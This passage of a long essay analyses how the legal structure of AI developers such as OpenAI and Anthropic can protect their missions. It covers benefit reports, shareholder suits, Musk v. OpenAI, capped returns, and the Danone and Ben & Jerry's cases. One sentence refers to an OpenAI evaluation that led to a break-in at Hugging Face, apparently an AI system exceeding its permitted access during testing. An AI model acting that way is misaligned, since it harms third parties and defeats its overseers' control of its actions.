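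In a more recent example, OpenAI's nonprofit commission advised the company in 2025 to keep nonprofit control and proposed ways to democratise AI, but its recommendations were not binding, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. OpenAI now argues that the public should have its say through government. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, says that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation. That is a reasonable position, but until laws give the public that say, OpenAI's managers and directors still make the decisions about its models.

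### The cost of disagreement

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann makes the best-known argument against sharing control among several groups. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), he asks why investors own most large companies while farmers own some dairies and lawyers own law firms, and answers that owners need similar interests. Investors mostly want the same thing from a company, and so do farmers selling milk to the same dairy. Owners who want different things spend time bargaining, form factions and sometimes reach decisions that are bad for the group as a whole. Hansmann found very few companies in which different classes of owner shared control, and thought these problems were the main reason.

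The nine-seat board can show what he had in mind. Suppose it must choose between releasing a model now, testing it for three more months, and shelving it:

- Investors (3 votes) prefer release, then testing, then shelving.
- Workers and the public's directors (4 votes) prefer testing, then shelving, then release.
- Users (2 votes) would rather the company improved its current model, so they prefer shelving. But if a new model is coming, they want it now and not in three months.

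Release beats testing by five votes to four, testing beats shelving by seven to two, and shelving beats release by six to three. Every option loses to another, so the result depends on the order of the votes. A chair who wants to release the model can hold the vote between testing and shelving first, then put the winner, testing, against release.

If changing course required six votes, this board would settle on testing. It could still move from release to shelving and from shelving to testing, but no proposal to abandon testing would get six votes. Different preferences might produce deadlock instead, so the rule doesn't remove Hansmann's problem.

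The German record partly supports him. Parity codetermination has lasted 50 years in some of Europe's largest companies, but with a casting vote that lets one side win. SCICs do share control and are growing in number, but they are small and often local, so their members may have more in common than an AI developer's investors and its worldwide public would.

Hansmann's own theory also contains a reply. He argues that a company should be owned by the group for which dealing with it by contract is most costly, unless the costs of ownership are even higher. Bystanders to an AI disaster have no contract with the developer. In the release example, ignoring outsiders costs them $9.5 billion on average. If a month of argument cost the developer $100 million, that would be about 1% of the harm it might prevent. Hansmann could answer that regulation would protect bystanders at lower cost, and where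 good regulation exists he would probably be right.

A founder can also make joint decisions easier by limiting what the groups vote on. An ordinary board can handle prices, office leases and hiring. Workers, users and the public could vote only on releasing a model above a stated capability, weakening the safety rules, changing the mission or selling the company. Each of these actions should require six of the nine votes, so that any two groups can block it.

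## Letting outsiders check and enforce the mission

Most people affected by an AI developer will never have a vote on its board. If the company abandons its mission, they depend on someone noticing and someone having the legal power to act, and these are often different people. A safety researcher may know about a dangerous release weeks in advance but have no right to sue over the mission, while a shareholder who has that right may know only what the company chooses to publish.

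### What a company has to report

A PBC accounts for its mission mainly in its benefit report. The Delaware Code requires the report to include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. Because the board picks both the objectives and the standards, a developer could set out to publish safety research, count its papers, and report success for a period in which it released a model its own testers had warned against.

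The company has to send the report only to its shareholders and only every two years, and an AI developer may release several new models in that time. The statute lets the charter or bylaws require more frequent reports, publication, and the use of an outside standard or certification. A founder who wants the public to see the reports should at least require the company to publish them, and to do so more often than every two years.

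The model act, which most other states follow, is stricter. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) explains that the act calls for an annual report, free on the company's website, that measures the company against a third-party standard. The company must also describe anything that hindered it from creating a public benefit, and file the report with the state. Most states omitted the filing rule from their own laws, but New York has it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Business Corporation Law Section 1708*. B Lab's policy director told Murray that Delaware's rules were weaker than B Lab would like. But even the model act expressly exempts the report from auditing.

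| | How often | Who sees the result | Outside standard? | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware PBC | At least every two years | Shareholders | Optional | Optional |
| Benefit corporation under the model act | Every year | Shareholders and the public | Required | Optional |
| French *société à mission* | Usually every two years for the outside check | The public | No, the company's own objectives | Required |
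| B Lab certificate | Periodically | The public, in summary | B Lab's | By B Lab |

In France, an independent verifier checks whether a *société à mission* has met the objectives in its articles, and the company must publish the verifier's opinion. If the opinion is negative, the French Commercial Code lets the public prosecutor or any interested person ask a court to make the company stop calling itself a *société à mission*. Outsiders in Delaware have no comparable right. The French penalty is mild, though, because the company loses only the label and can otherwise carry on as before.

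A company that fails to meet B Lab's standards risks losing only its certificate. Certification is voluntary, and in 2015 it cost from $500 to more than $50,000 a year, depending on revenue. A developer could also treat its workers and the environment well enough to pass and still release a model that helps somebody attack a power grid. For a useful outside check, an AI developer needs outsiders who test models.

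### How many companies report at all

In July 2014 Murray looked for the reports of every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Of the 123 companies, 100 were still active, and only eight of those had a report. He had expected between 30% and 60% to comply. Of the 24 active companies without a website, 22 didn't answer his messages and the other two admitted they had never written a report. Leaving out the 22 raises the compliance rate only from 8% to about 10%.

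These companies were young and mostly small, and some may hardly have been trading. One told Murray that it had no report because it had no revenue yet, though the law makes no such exception. But a larger study five years later was also discouraging. Wilburn and Wilburn's *Benefit Corporations* (2019) examined 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report. The excellent reports came from companies that had cared about social responsibility before they changed their legal form, or that had held a B Lab certificate. The reporting duty seems to have had little effect on the other companies.

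The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023) describes similar results from a computer analysis of the reports' text. Companies certified by B Lab wrote the most extensive reports, followed by uncertified companies that mentioned B Lab, and then the rest. This may show that private certification improves reporting, or only that conscientious companies get certified. Length is also a poor measure of a report's honesty. Riso (2025), in *Sustainable but Not Accountable*, notes that little research exists on the quality of legally required reports, and warns that poor ones may be a sign of "benefit washing", in which a company claims the status without doing the work it requires.

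Companies ignore the duty to report partly because little happens if they do. Murray found that most states set no specific penalty for failing to report, and that a customer can't sue over a missing report even if the company admits it never wrote one. Delaware's rules are worse for outsiders, because a PBC there may lawfully keep its report from the public, so they can't count how many companies comply.

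OpenAI is an exception because its agreements with two attorneys general require it to publish a report on its mission every year. The Grunin Center points out that these agreements don't specify what OpenAI must measure, how to choose the measures, or what to compare the results with. A useful report from an AI developer would give the dates on which the board saw each model's safety results, list every recommendation to delay or withhold a model, and name anyone who overruled one. A dishonest company could leave something out, but an employee could expose that specific lie.

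### Who can sue

Members of the public can't sue over the balancing duty, since under section 365(b) a PBC's directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by what the company does.

Section 367 limits which shareholders can sue. They must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

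Because OpenAI is unlisted, suing requires 2% of its shares, which would be worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Amazon's unconditional commitment of $15 billion in that funding round would buy about 1.8% of the company at that price, so Amazon could not have sued based on that investment alone. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own enough to sue, but the Foundation can already replace the directors, and Microsoft would probably have commercial reasons for suing. If OpenAI went public at the same valuation, the threshold would fall to $2 million.

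Anthropic has already crossed that line. Its shares began trading at $111.50, so $2 million bought about 18,000 of them. A pension fund could easily own that many, and so could 1,000 worried customers with $2,000 each. But Delaware generally requires shareholders who bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, to have owned stock when the disputed decision was made, so a group that buys shares after a reckless release is too late to sue over it. Shareholders would also have to ask the board to act first, or show that asking would be pointless.

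The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't sue, although its purpose is to protect Anthropic's mission. Its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the stock and presumably has no market value. Google and Amazon probably could sue, because section 367 bases the threshold on shares rather than votes. This looks like an oversight that would be cheap to correct. Anthropic could give the trust $2 million of ordinary stock, about a millionth of the company, without giving the trustees any personal stake.

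A low threshold also makes it easier for people who don't care about the mission to sue. A rival could buy $2 million of shares as easily as a charity could. Courts should dismiss most weak cases under the safe harbour, but a rival might sue mainly to obtain documents or delay a product.

The larger problem is that few shareholders have a reason to bring a good case. If the developer in the release example were worth $500 billion, a shareholder with $2 million of stock would lose about $6,000 by stopping the release. Many people would give up $6,000 to spare outsiders an expected $9.5 billion of harm, but far fewer would also pay a law firm millions of dollars that they could not recover if they lost.

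As worded, section 367 covers only suits over the balancing duty, so some lawsuits fall outside it. If a charter forbids any release before outside testers have reported, a shareholder with only a few shares could arguably sue if the company broke that rule. Shareholders with a proper purpose can also ask to inspect certain company records, which the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* failed to do. And investors in a listed company can sue over false statements that cost them money. Anthropic may therefore face more legal risk from a misleading statement about safety in its prospectus than from a decision that neglects safety.

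### What a successful shareholder would get

Shareholders who won a balancing case would rarely get damages from the directors, since most charters bar damages for carelessness. The model act also exempts directors from damages for failing to create a public benefit. Any money recovered in a derivative suit would go to the company.

The useful remedy is a court order. A judge could stop a sale or release that the board had approved without informing itself, declare that the directors had breached their duty, or make them reconsider. But the judge would be very unlikely to tell them how to weigh the public's interests. In the release example, a court might delay the launch until the directors had read the safety report. After discussing it, they could approve the same launch a week later.

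That week might still matter, because other people could learn about the danger from the court papers, and directors who had read a frightening report might change their minds. A cautious director can also object more easily once a judge has ordered the board to reconsider. An AI developer's lawyers know this, so the threat of a suit may have more effect than the suit itself.

### Attorneys general and two kinds of company

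State attorneys general are the main regulators of charities. In California, for example, the attorney general can investigate a charity, sue to recover assets it has misused, and ask a court to remove its directors. Powers like these let two states set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring.

Delaware's PBC statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balancing duty. The attorney general can still act against a PBC that breaks consumer or competition law, and can ask a court to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers. But these powers apply to ordinary shareholder companies too, and revoking a charter would be far too severe a response to a board that gave safety too little weight.

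Nevada's benefit corporation law is stricter than Delaware's in some ways, but in neither state can the attorney general sue a company simply for neglecting its public benefit. Nevada follows the model act, which lets only the company itself and insiders such as shareholders and directors sue over the mission, unless the charter names somebody else. Unlike Delaware, Nevada requires annual, public reports, though Murray lists it among the majority of states where companies don't have to file them with a government office.

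Where the law lets a founder name somebody else who can bring a claim, the founder could choose a safety organisation or a group of users. Delaware's section 367 doesn't provide this power, so a founder there would have to give the outsider shares or a separate contract.

The Grunin Center expects attorneys general to become central to the oversight of AI companies that are PBCs, such as Anthropic. This seems doubtful, since attorneys general had power over OpenAI because a charity owned the assets and controlled the business, and Anthropic has never had a parent charity. The Grunin Center also acknowledges that attorneys general have limited capacity and that OpenAI's size and fame probably explain much of the attention it received. A small charity with a risky AI subsidiary might get no attention from them.

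### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best test so far of whether a private person can hold an AI developer to its original mission. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had broken a promise to keep the organization an open-source nonprofit.

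Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. The law may treat a gift as a trust if it was given for a specific charitable purpose, but not if it was given for a charity's general purposes. The recipient can't use a gift held in trust for anything else. Musk also accused the defendants of fraud and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping them.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She wrote that whether Musk's gifts had created a trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reported that she would probably have blocked the plan if she had been sure the gifts had created a trust.

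OpenAI then argued that Musk had no standing, because a donor can't normally police a charity. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January 2026. Her reasoning, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, relies on a 1964 decision in which the California Supreme Court allowed people with a special interest in a charity to sue alongside the attorney general, partly because the attorney general can't watch every charity. A later California court had let a donor sue over a professorship that he said a university had failed to fill properly. Musk claimed that he too had attached conditions to his gifts. He had given through intermediaries that legally owned the money once they received it, but the judge held that this didn't matter because they had passed it on as he advised.

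A donor may have standing to sue even when a customer does not. A donor who wants to rely on this should put the conditions in writing. Musk's lawyers had to assemble evidence of his conditions from old emails, and the judge left the question of whether he had set any for trial.

The trial did not settle that question, because on 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The cut-off for the trust claim was therefore August 2021. Musk said he had grasped the full extent of the change only in 2023,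 but in September 2020 he had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

The verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept its promises. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal that International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported later that summer came from his company xAI in a separate lawsuit about trade secrets.

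Time limits are a serious obstacle to anyone who wants to sue over mission drift, because drift is gradual. OpenAI set up a company with capped profits in 2019, took more of Microsoft's money in 2021 and 2023, and became a PBC in 2025. Anyone who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in charge. By the time the change was obvious, a court could say that the plaintiff should have noticed years earlier. Delaware courts usually apply a three-year limit to claims against directors too, so a PBC's shareholders could face the same problem. A charter could help by requiring the company to announce every significant change to its structure or safety rules and explain how it affects the mission, so that shareholders know when the time limit starts.

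Musk's demands show that charity law can offer much broader remedies than the balancing duty. Shortly before the trial, he asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers of the business, undo the restructuring, and make the defendants hand their gains to the charity. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI due to statute of limitations* reports that he sought $150 billion in damages. Two attorneys general had let the restructuring through, so a court might well have refused to undo it, but a shareholder suing under section 365 could hardly have asked for that remedy.

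OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. That may be true, since Musk had founded xAI the year before he sued. Anyone who can afford years of litigation against a leading AI developer is quite likely to be a rival or a large investor.

The lawsuit did reveal more about a developer's internal workings than any benefit report has, but the public got this information only because a hostile billionaire sued. Under oath, OpenAI confirmed that it had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit after creating the for-profit company. Brockman had to hand over private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that turning OpenAI into a business without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Zico Kolter's account of how often the Foundation's safety committee had delayed models also came from this trial.

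### Checks that apply whatever the legal form

Some outside checks apply to a developer because of what it builds, so they cover Google DeepMind and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. The value of any such law depends heavily on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own safety policy, the developer can pass by writing a weak one. The auditor can still catch a company that skips tests it promised, which a benefit report probably wouldn't reveal. Auditors generally can't stop a release, so a state that wants audits to change decisions has to let an official act on a bad result. It should also prevent developers from choosing an auditor for being lenient.

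The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has wider coverage but is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could see only what its contract with the company allowed. If a company ignored its auditor, neither the government nor the public could use the accord to make it comply. A developer could let shareholders enforce its promises by copying them into its charter.

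Evaluators embedded in a company could see the most. Dario Amodei proposed embedding them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An outside tester usually gets a nearly finished model for a limited time, while an embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, read the staff's warnings and see what managers do about them. When OpenAI's staff advised against stopping the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, an embedded evaluator might have disagreed while there was still time to stop it.

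Seeing a danger doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop it, however. If the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can dismiss them, they will be careful about what they say. They also have to keep some findings confidential, because publishing details of a security flaw may help criminals use it. A developer could address both problems with a contract that lets evaluators take any concern straight to the trust or foundation that appoints its directors, and publish a version without the dangerous details if nobody responds within 30 days. The same trust or foundation should choose the evaluators, and the company should need its consent to dismiss them.

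## Raising capital without losing the mission

Investors can pressure a company to drop any of these checks by refusing to fund its next model until it does. Founders therefore need protections that still hold when the company is short of cash.

### How money changes control

Ordinary shares usually carry votes, so founders who keep selling them eventually lose control of the board. Investors without votes also have influence, because the company may need more money later. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in cash and spends $2.5 billion a month more than it earns. An investor offers $40 billion if the company scraps a limit on profits. The directors can lawfully refuse, but the company will run out of cash in eight months unless they raise money elsewhere.

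In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) report that OpenAI seems to have become a PBC partly because the Japanese investment group SoftBank made new funding conditional on an end to OpenAI's profit cap. SoftBank got the cap removed even though it had no power to appoint or remove the charity's directors.

A supplier can have the same kind of influence, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025. Observers believe that a large part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was cloud computing credits, and Altman once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work. No class of shares protects a company against a supplier it can't replace. A company can reduce both dangers by raising money long before it has to and renting computers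 from several suppliers.

### Keeping votes while selling shares

When a company issues new shares, every existing holder owns a smaller fraction of it. If new investors take 10% of the enlarged company, each existing holder's percentage shrinks by a tenth, so a 26% stake becomes 23.4%. If the new investors pay a fair price, the holder loses no money. In a company worth $900 billion, the 26% stake was worth $234 billion. The new investors pay $100 billion, which makes the company worth $1 trillion, and 23.4% of that is also $234 billion.

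Successive rounds of fundraising dilute the votes attached to existing ordinary shares, but not a separate right to appoint directors.

| Rounds, each selling 10% of the enlarged company | A stake that began at 26% | Votes that began at 51% | A separate right to appoint the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 51% | Whole |
| 1 | 23.4% | 45.9% | Whole |
| 5 | 15.4% | 30.1% | Whole |
| 10 | 9.1% | 17.8% | Whole |

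A founder who relies on owning 51% of the shares loses the majority in the first funding round. The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors is separate from the size of its stake, and according to Fried and Reiter, the foundation can retain that right by keeping just one share of its special stock. Dilution may even make such a holder more impartial, because it has less money at stake. In the release example, a 26% holder would gain $390 million if the release went ahead, compared with about $136 million for a 9.1% holder.

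Selling non-voting shares has much the same effect as a separate appointment right. The buyers get a claim on profits, and if they dislike what the board does, they can only sell or refuse to buy more. Bosch, the German engineering group, and Patagonia, the clothing company, have separated votes from profits almost completely. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of Bosch's shares but has no control rights, and a separate trust has 93% of the votes. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia gave its voting shares to a purpose trust and its non-voting shares to a nonprofit. But as Fried and Reiter point out, neither company has outside investors looking for a return, so neither had to persuade anyone to pay for shares without votes.

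Founder shares, which carry extra votes, let founders block a takeover but don't stop them from selling the company themselves. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield kept control of their ice cream company, Ben & Jerry's, through a second class of shares when it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. Founders who doubt they would refuse such an offer should give their votes to another body while they still hold them.

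### Capping what investors earn

Under OpenAI's old structure, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion, and the charity was entitled to anything above that.

Suppose the $10 million bought 1% of the company and later rounds never diluted it. The cap would have no effect until the company's equity was worth more than $100 billion. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $8.52 billion without a cap. With the cap, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would get the other $7.52 billion, even though the limit looked almost meaningless in 2019.

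A cap also changes how much risk investors want the company to take. Suppose the company can choose between a safe plan that will make it worth $100 billion and a gamble with a 1 in 5 chance of making it worth $1 trillion and a 4 in 5 chance of making it worthless. Without a cap, an investor with a 1% stake expects $1 billion from the safe plan and $2 billion from the gamble. If the investor's return is capped at $1 billion, the expected return from the gamble falls to $200 million, so the investor will prefer the safe plan. But the charity, which collects everything above the cap, expects nothing from this investor's stake under the safe plan and $1.8 billion under the gamble. The cap therefore gives the charity, rather than the investor, a financial reason to gamble, which is an improvement only if the charity's directors care more about the mission than about the size of its endowment.

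Caps are also hard to maintain as a company grows. If someone invested at a valuation of $852 billion, a 100-fold cap would not take effect until the company was worth about $85 trillion, far more than any company has been worth. A threefold cap would matter, but it might drive that investor to a rival. The founders therefore have to set a new multiple in each round, and each time investors can bargain for a higher one or for no cap.

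OpenAI's charity exchanged its claim to the profits above the caps for its 26% stake and a warrant for more shares. The exchange will probably leave the charity better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse off if OpenAI becomes so valuable that most early investors would have reached their caps, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

### Supermajorities and the way out

A charter can require more than a simple majority for some changes, such as two-thirds of the votes to amend the mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders can't repeal such a requirement by a smaller vote than it sets. But it protects the mission only while loyal shareholders hold more than a third of the votes. If a charity had 26% of the votes, it would need allies with a little over 7% to block a change. After one more round of fundraising diluted its share, it would need allies with about 10%.

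Supermajority requirements can also protect investors from directors chosen to defend the mission. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's charter before its listing allowed for board decisions that needed either the approval of 61% of the directors or the consent of a director elected by certain investors. The trust's directors held four of the seven seats, or 57%, too few to approve these decisions on their own. The agreement listing the decisions was private, so outsiders couldn't tell how much power the trust's majority had.

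Delaware used to require a company to get approval from holders of two-thirds of its stock before becoming a PBC or giving up that status. A 2020 amendment reduced this to a majority, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Legislature Passes Amendment on Public Benefit Corporations*. The amendment also removed the special appraisal rights that had let objecting shareholders demand a cash payment for their shares. These rights had frequently deterred companies from becoming PBCs, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020).

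The reform was meant to attract companies to the form, and it probably helped, but it also made leaving easier. It became law within six weeks. Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020) shows that a legislator introduced the bill on 5 June 2020 and the governor signed it on 16 July, and *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), by the law firm Potter Anderson, confirms that it took effect the same day. A founder who had relied on the statute's two-thirds rule lost that protection just as quickly, so founders should write the rule into the charter.

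Giving the body that guards the mission a veto is better still, because new shares can't dilute a veto. The OpenAI Foundation's veto over changes to the mission would presumably also cover dropping PBC status.

The history of xAI shows that a voting threshold offers little protection when one person can meet it. The company had promised to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. It gave up its benefit status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI and accusing it of betraying its mission. Goodwin notes that almost all states with benefit corporation laws had a two-thirds rule for some major changes, so xAI may have had to meet a higher threshold than a Delaware company would, but a founder who controlled the votes could still have met it.

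The change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. xAI was no longer a benefit corporation when SpaceX later absorbed it. In May 2026, Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, according to TASS's *Стартап Маска xAI станет подразделением SpaceX*.

### DeepMind asked after the sale

Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in January 2014. DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years for more independence, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. One of their ideas was to adopt a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

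The argument had some merit, but Google had little reason to accept it. It already owned DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019, and was paying for its research. The founders could threaten to resign, but they could no longer sell to somebody else. They could have made an independent structure a condition of the sale in early 2014, when Google wanted the company and other buyers were reportedly interested. Google might have paid less or walked away, and DeepMind might then have run out of money. Even so, that was the time to negotiate for independence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

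### Danone changed its purpose and left the votes alone

Danone's shareholders approved its new status as a *société à mission* in June 2020 with more than 99% of the votes. Emmanuel Faber was then both chairman and chief executive. During the next few months the pandemic hurt sales of bottled water, and Danone's shares did worse than Nestlé's and Unilever's. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, pressed for new leadership, although Artisan owned only about 3% of the company. On 1 March 2021 the board said Faber would step down as chief executive but remain chairman. Two weeks later it removed him as chairman too.

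The investors complained mainly about Danone's results, and Faber had angered trade unions with a plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs. So his removal isn't clear evidence that shareholders had turned against the mission, and Danone kept its legal status afterwards. But adopting a new purpose didn't change who could dismiss him. The vote of more than 99% for that purpose in June 2020 was also a poor guide to how shareholders would behave later, because it didn't require them to give anything up.

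### Ben & Jerry's and two owners

Ben & Jerry's secured protection for its social mission before Unilever bought it in 2000. The two companies agreed on a board of 11 directors, nine of them independent. The independent directors elected their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. These directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

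For about 20 years, according to Fried and Reiter, the two sides settled their disputes in private. The independent directors say that when the chief executive wanted to close a Vermont factory in 2008, they objected and Unilever kept it open. If so, the structure protected a town that the closure would have badly hurt.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. It said that selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values. Against the independent directors' wishes, the chief executive added a sentence saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors told NBC that this did not reflect their position.

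Several US states had laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued Unilever that July and settled in December, then sued again in 2024.

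Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's into a new company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which it spun off in December 2025. Magnum changed the bylaws to set a nine-year term limit that applied to current directors, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the new rules.

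The independent directors could make an announcement, but they did not control the managers who would carry it out or what the owner did with the licence. They also disagreed with Unilever about whether the dispute fell under the company's "historical social mission", which the agreement allowed to "evolve". A founder who wants to divide power this way should list the decisions the independent directors control, name an arbitrator who can rule on a disputed case within weeks, and require the directors' consent to any bylaw that affects their own seats.

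### Controllers with nothing to lose

Fried and Reiter see Ben & Jerry's as a warning to anyone who invests in OpenAI or Anthropic. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Nobody can measure how much guardians have benefited humanity, so nobody can reward them for it. Nor can anyone outside their own circle replace them.

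Guardians who own no shares also lose no money when they are wrong. Cohen and Greenfield, by contrast, were the largest shareholders in Ben & Jerry's before the sale, so they lost money themselves when supporting a cause reduced the company's profits. If guardians without shares block the $2 billion release because of a danger that turns out not to exist, investors bear the entire loss.

Critics usually say that guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter agree that they may, but think guardians can also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission at once, which they call "double trouble." At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors wanted to end sales in the territories but ended up giving the licensee the right to continue them indefinitely. The other example is the failed dismissal of Sam Altman, which put OpenAI's investors at risk. Some safety-minded researchers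 later left.

The harm to investors at Ben & Jerry's is less certain than Fried and Reiter suggest. They note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but the company had also published disappointing results and warned about rising costs. Its chief executive left after a failed attempt to buy another business. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever shares, less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a related arbitration. The lawsuits and the diversion of managers' time did harm Unilever, though, and its shareholders had no way to remove the people responsible.

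Investors who fear guardians can pay less for shares, refuse to buy, or ask for a way to dismiss the guardians. Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch", their name for the failsafe that Anthropic's shareholders had against its trust before the listing. They think it made a disaster like those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI much less likely. They also advise regulators not to expect many companies to install guardians voluntarily. They doubt that one or two developers with guardians would do much good if rivals without guardians took up the projects those developers refused.

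Their recommendation is mainly for the benefit of investors, and they say they don't know whether fully protected guardians at OpenAI are good for society. They expect shareholders not to use a kill switch when humanity is really at risk. But in the release example, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Many shareholders would dismiss that risk, and shareholders would gain $1.5 billion on average by removing the directors who took it seriously. So a kill switch offers the public little protection against unlikely but enormous dangers.

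### Staff and suppliers who want the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which borrows its title from Hart and Zingales, warns of the opposite failure, in which the people meant to protect the mission do too little. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders while creating a more dangerous group it calls "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and can cripple the company by leaving.

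Employees paid only a salary might prefer a cautious company, because they lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if it does extremely well. Owning shares reverses this preference. A sale of employees' stock in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so a $1 million stake had grown to about $2.8 million. During the crisis over Altman, outside investors were withdrawing from such sales and considering writing their OpenAI shares down to zero. Skilled AI researchers could also find another job within days, so they risked little by threatening to resign.

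The chapter describes its account of OpenAI's crisis as speculative. Regardless of what they stood to gain, employees may have trusted Altman more than they trusted directors who gave them almost no explanation. The chapter also appeared before the October 2025 restructuring, so it doesn't cover the Foundation's current powers.

### Starting a fight and winning it

The two arguments are compatible. Fried and Reiter explain why people with no money at stake might start a fight with investors, and *Amoral Drift* explains why they might lose it. The directors at OpenAI and the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had enough power to cause a crisis but not enough to get their way. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but couldn't do without the staff and Microsoft. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever controlled the managers and the money.

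This counts against giving guardians only a drastic power, such as dismissing the chief executive. Directors who can order another month of tests don't need the staff to choose sides. Zico Kolter's testimony about the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested is weak evidence that smaller powers work better.

The other cases fit neither argument well. Danone had no guardians, and ordinary shareholders pushed out its chief executive. *Amoral Drift* treats shareholder pressure as a minor threat to AI startups because they are private, but Anthropic is now listed and OpenAI may follow. The obstacle was a single owner at DeepMind and the founder at xAI. A company that protects itself only against its staff, or only against its guardians, can still lose its mission to older threats such as shareholders, a single owner or a founder.

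Investors have so far been less worried about guardians than Fried and Reiter would expect. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 although its investors can't remove the Foundation. By the time Anthropic went public, outside investors no longer had a kill switch they could use without the founders, yet they paid more per share than Anthropic had told them to expect. They may have been reassured that the founders own large stakes and can outvote the trust on many important matters, or they may have assumed that the trustees would never do anything drastic.

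Some founders will also accept the lower share price that comes with this risk. If buyers see a 5% chance that guardians will destroy half of a company's value, they should pay about 2.5% less for its shares. A developer that would otherwise have raised $100 billion would raise $97.5 billion.

### Making it expensive to abandon the mission

*Amoral Drift* considers two ways to reduce the pressure from staff and suppliers. The first is to pay employees in shares and give them more if the company meets its safety goals. An employee might receive 1,000 shares after three years if the company met the goals and 600 if it didn't. The board could set easy goals, so the chapter suggests that an outside body such as Anthropic's trust should judge the results. But some dangers may appear only long after the three years, and few recruits would wait 20 years for their pay.

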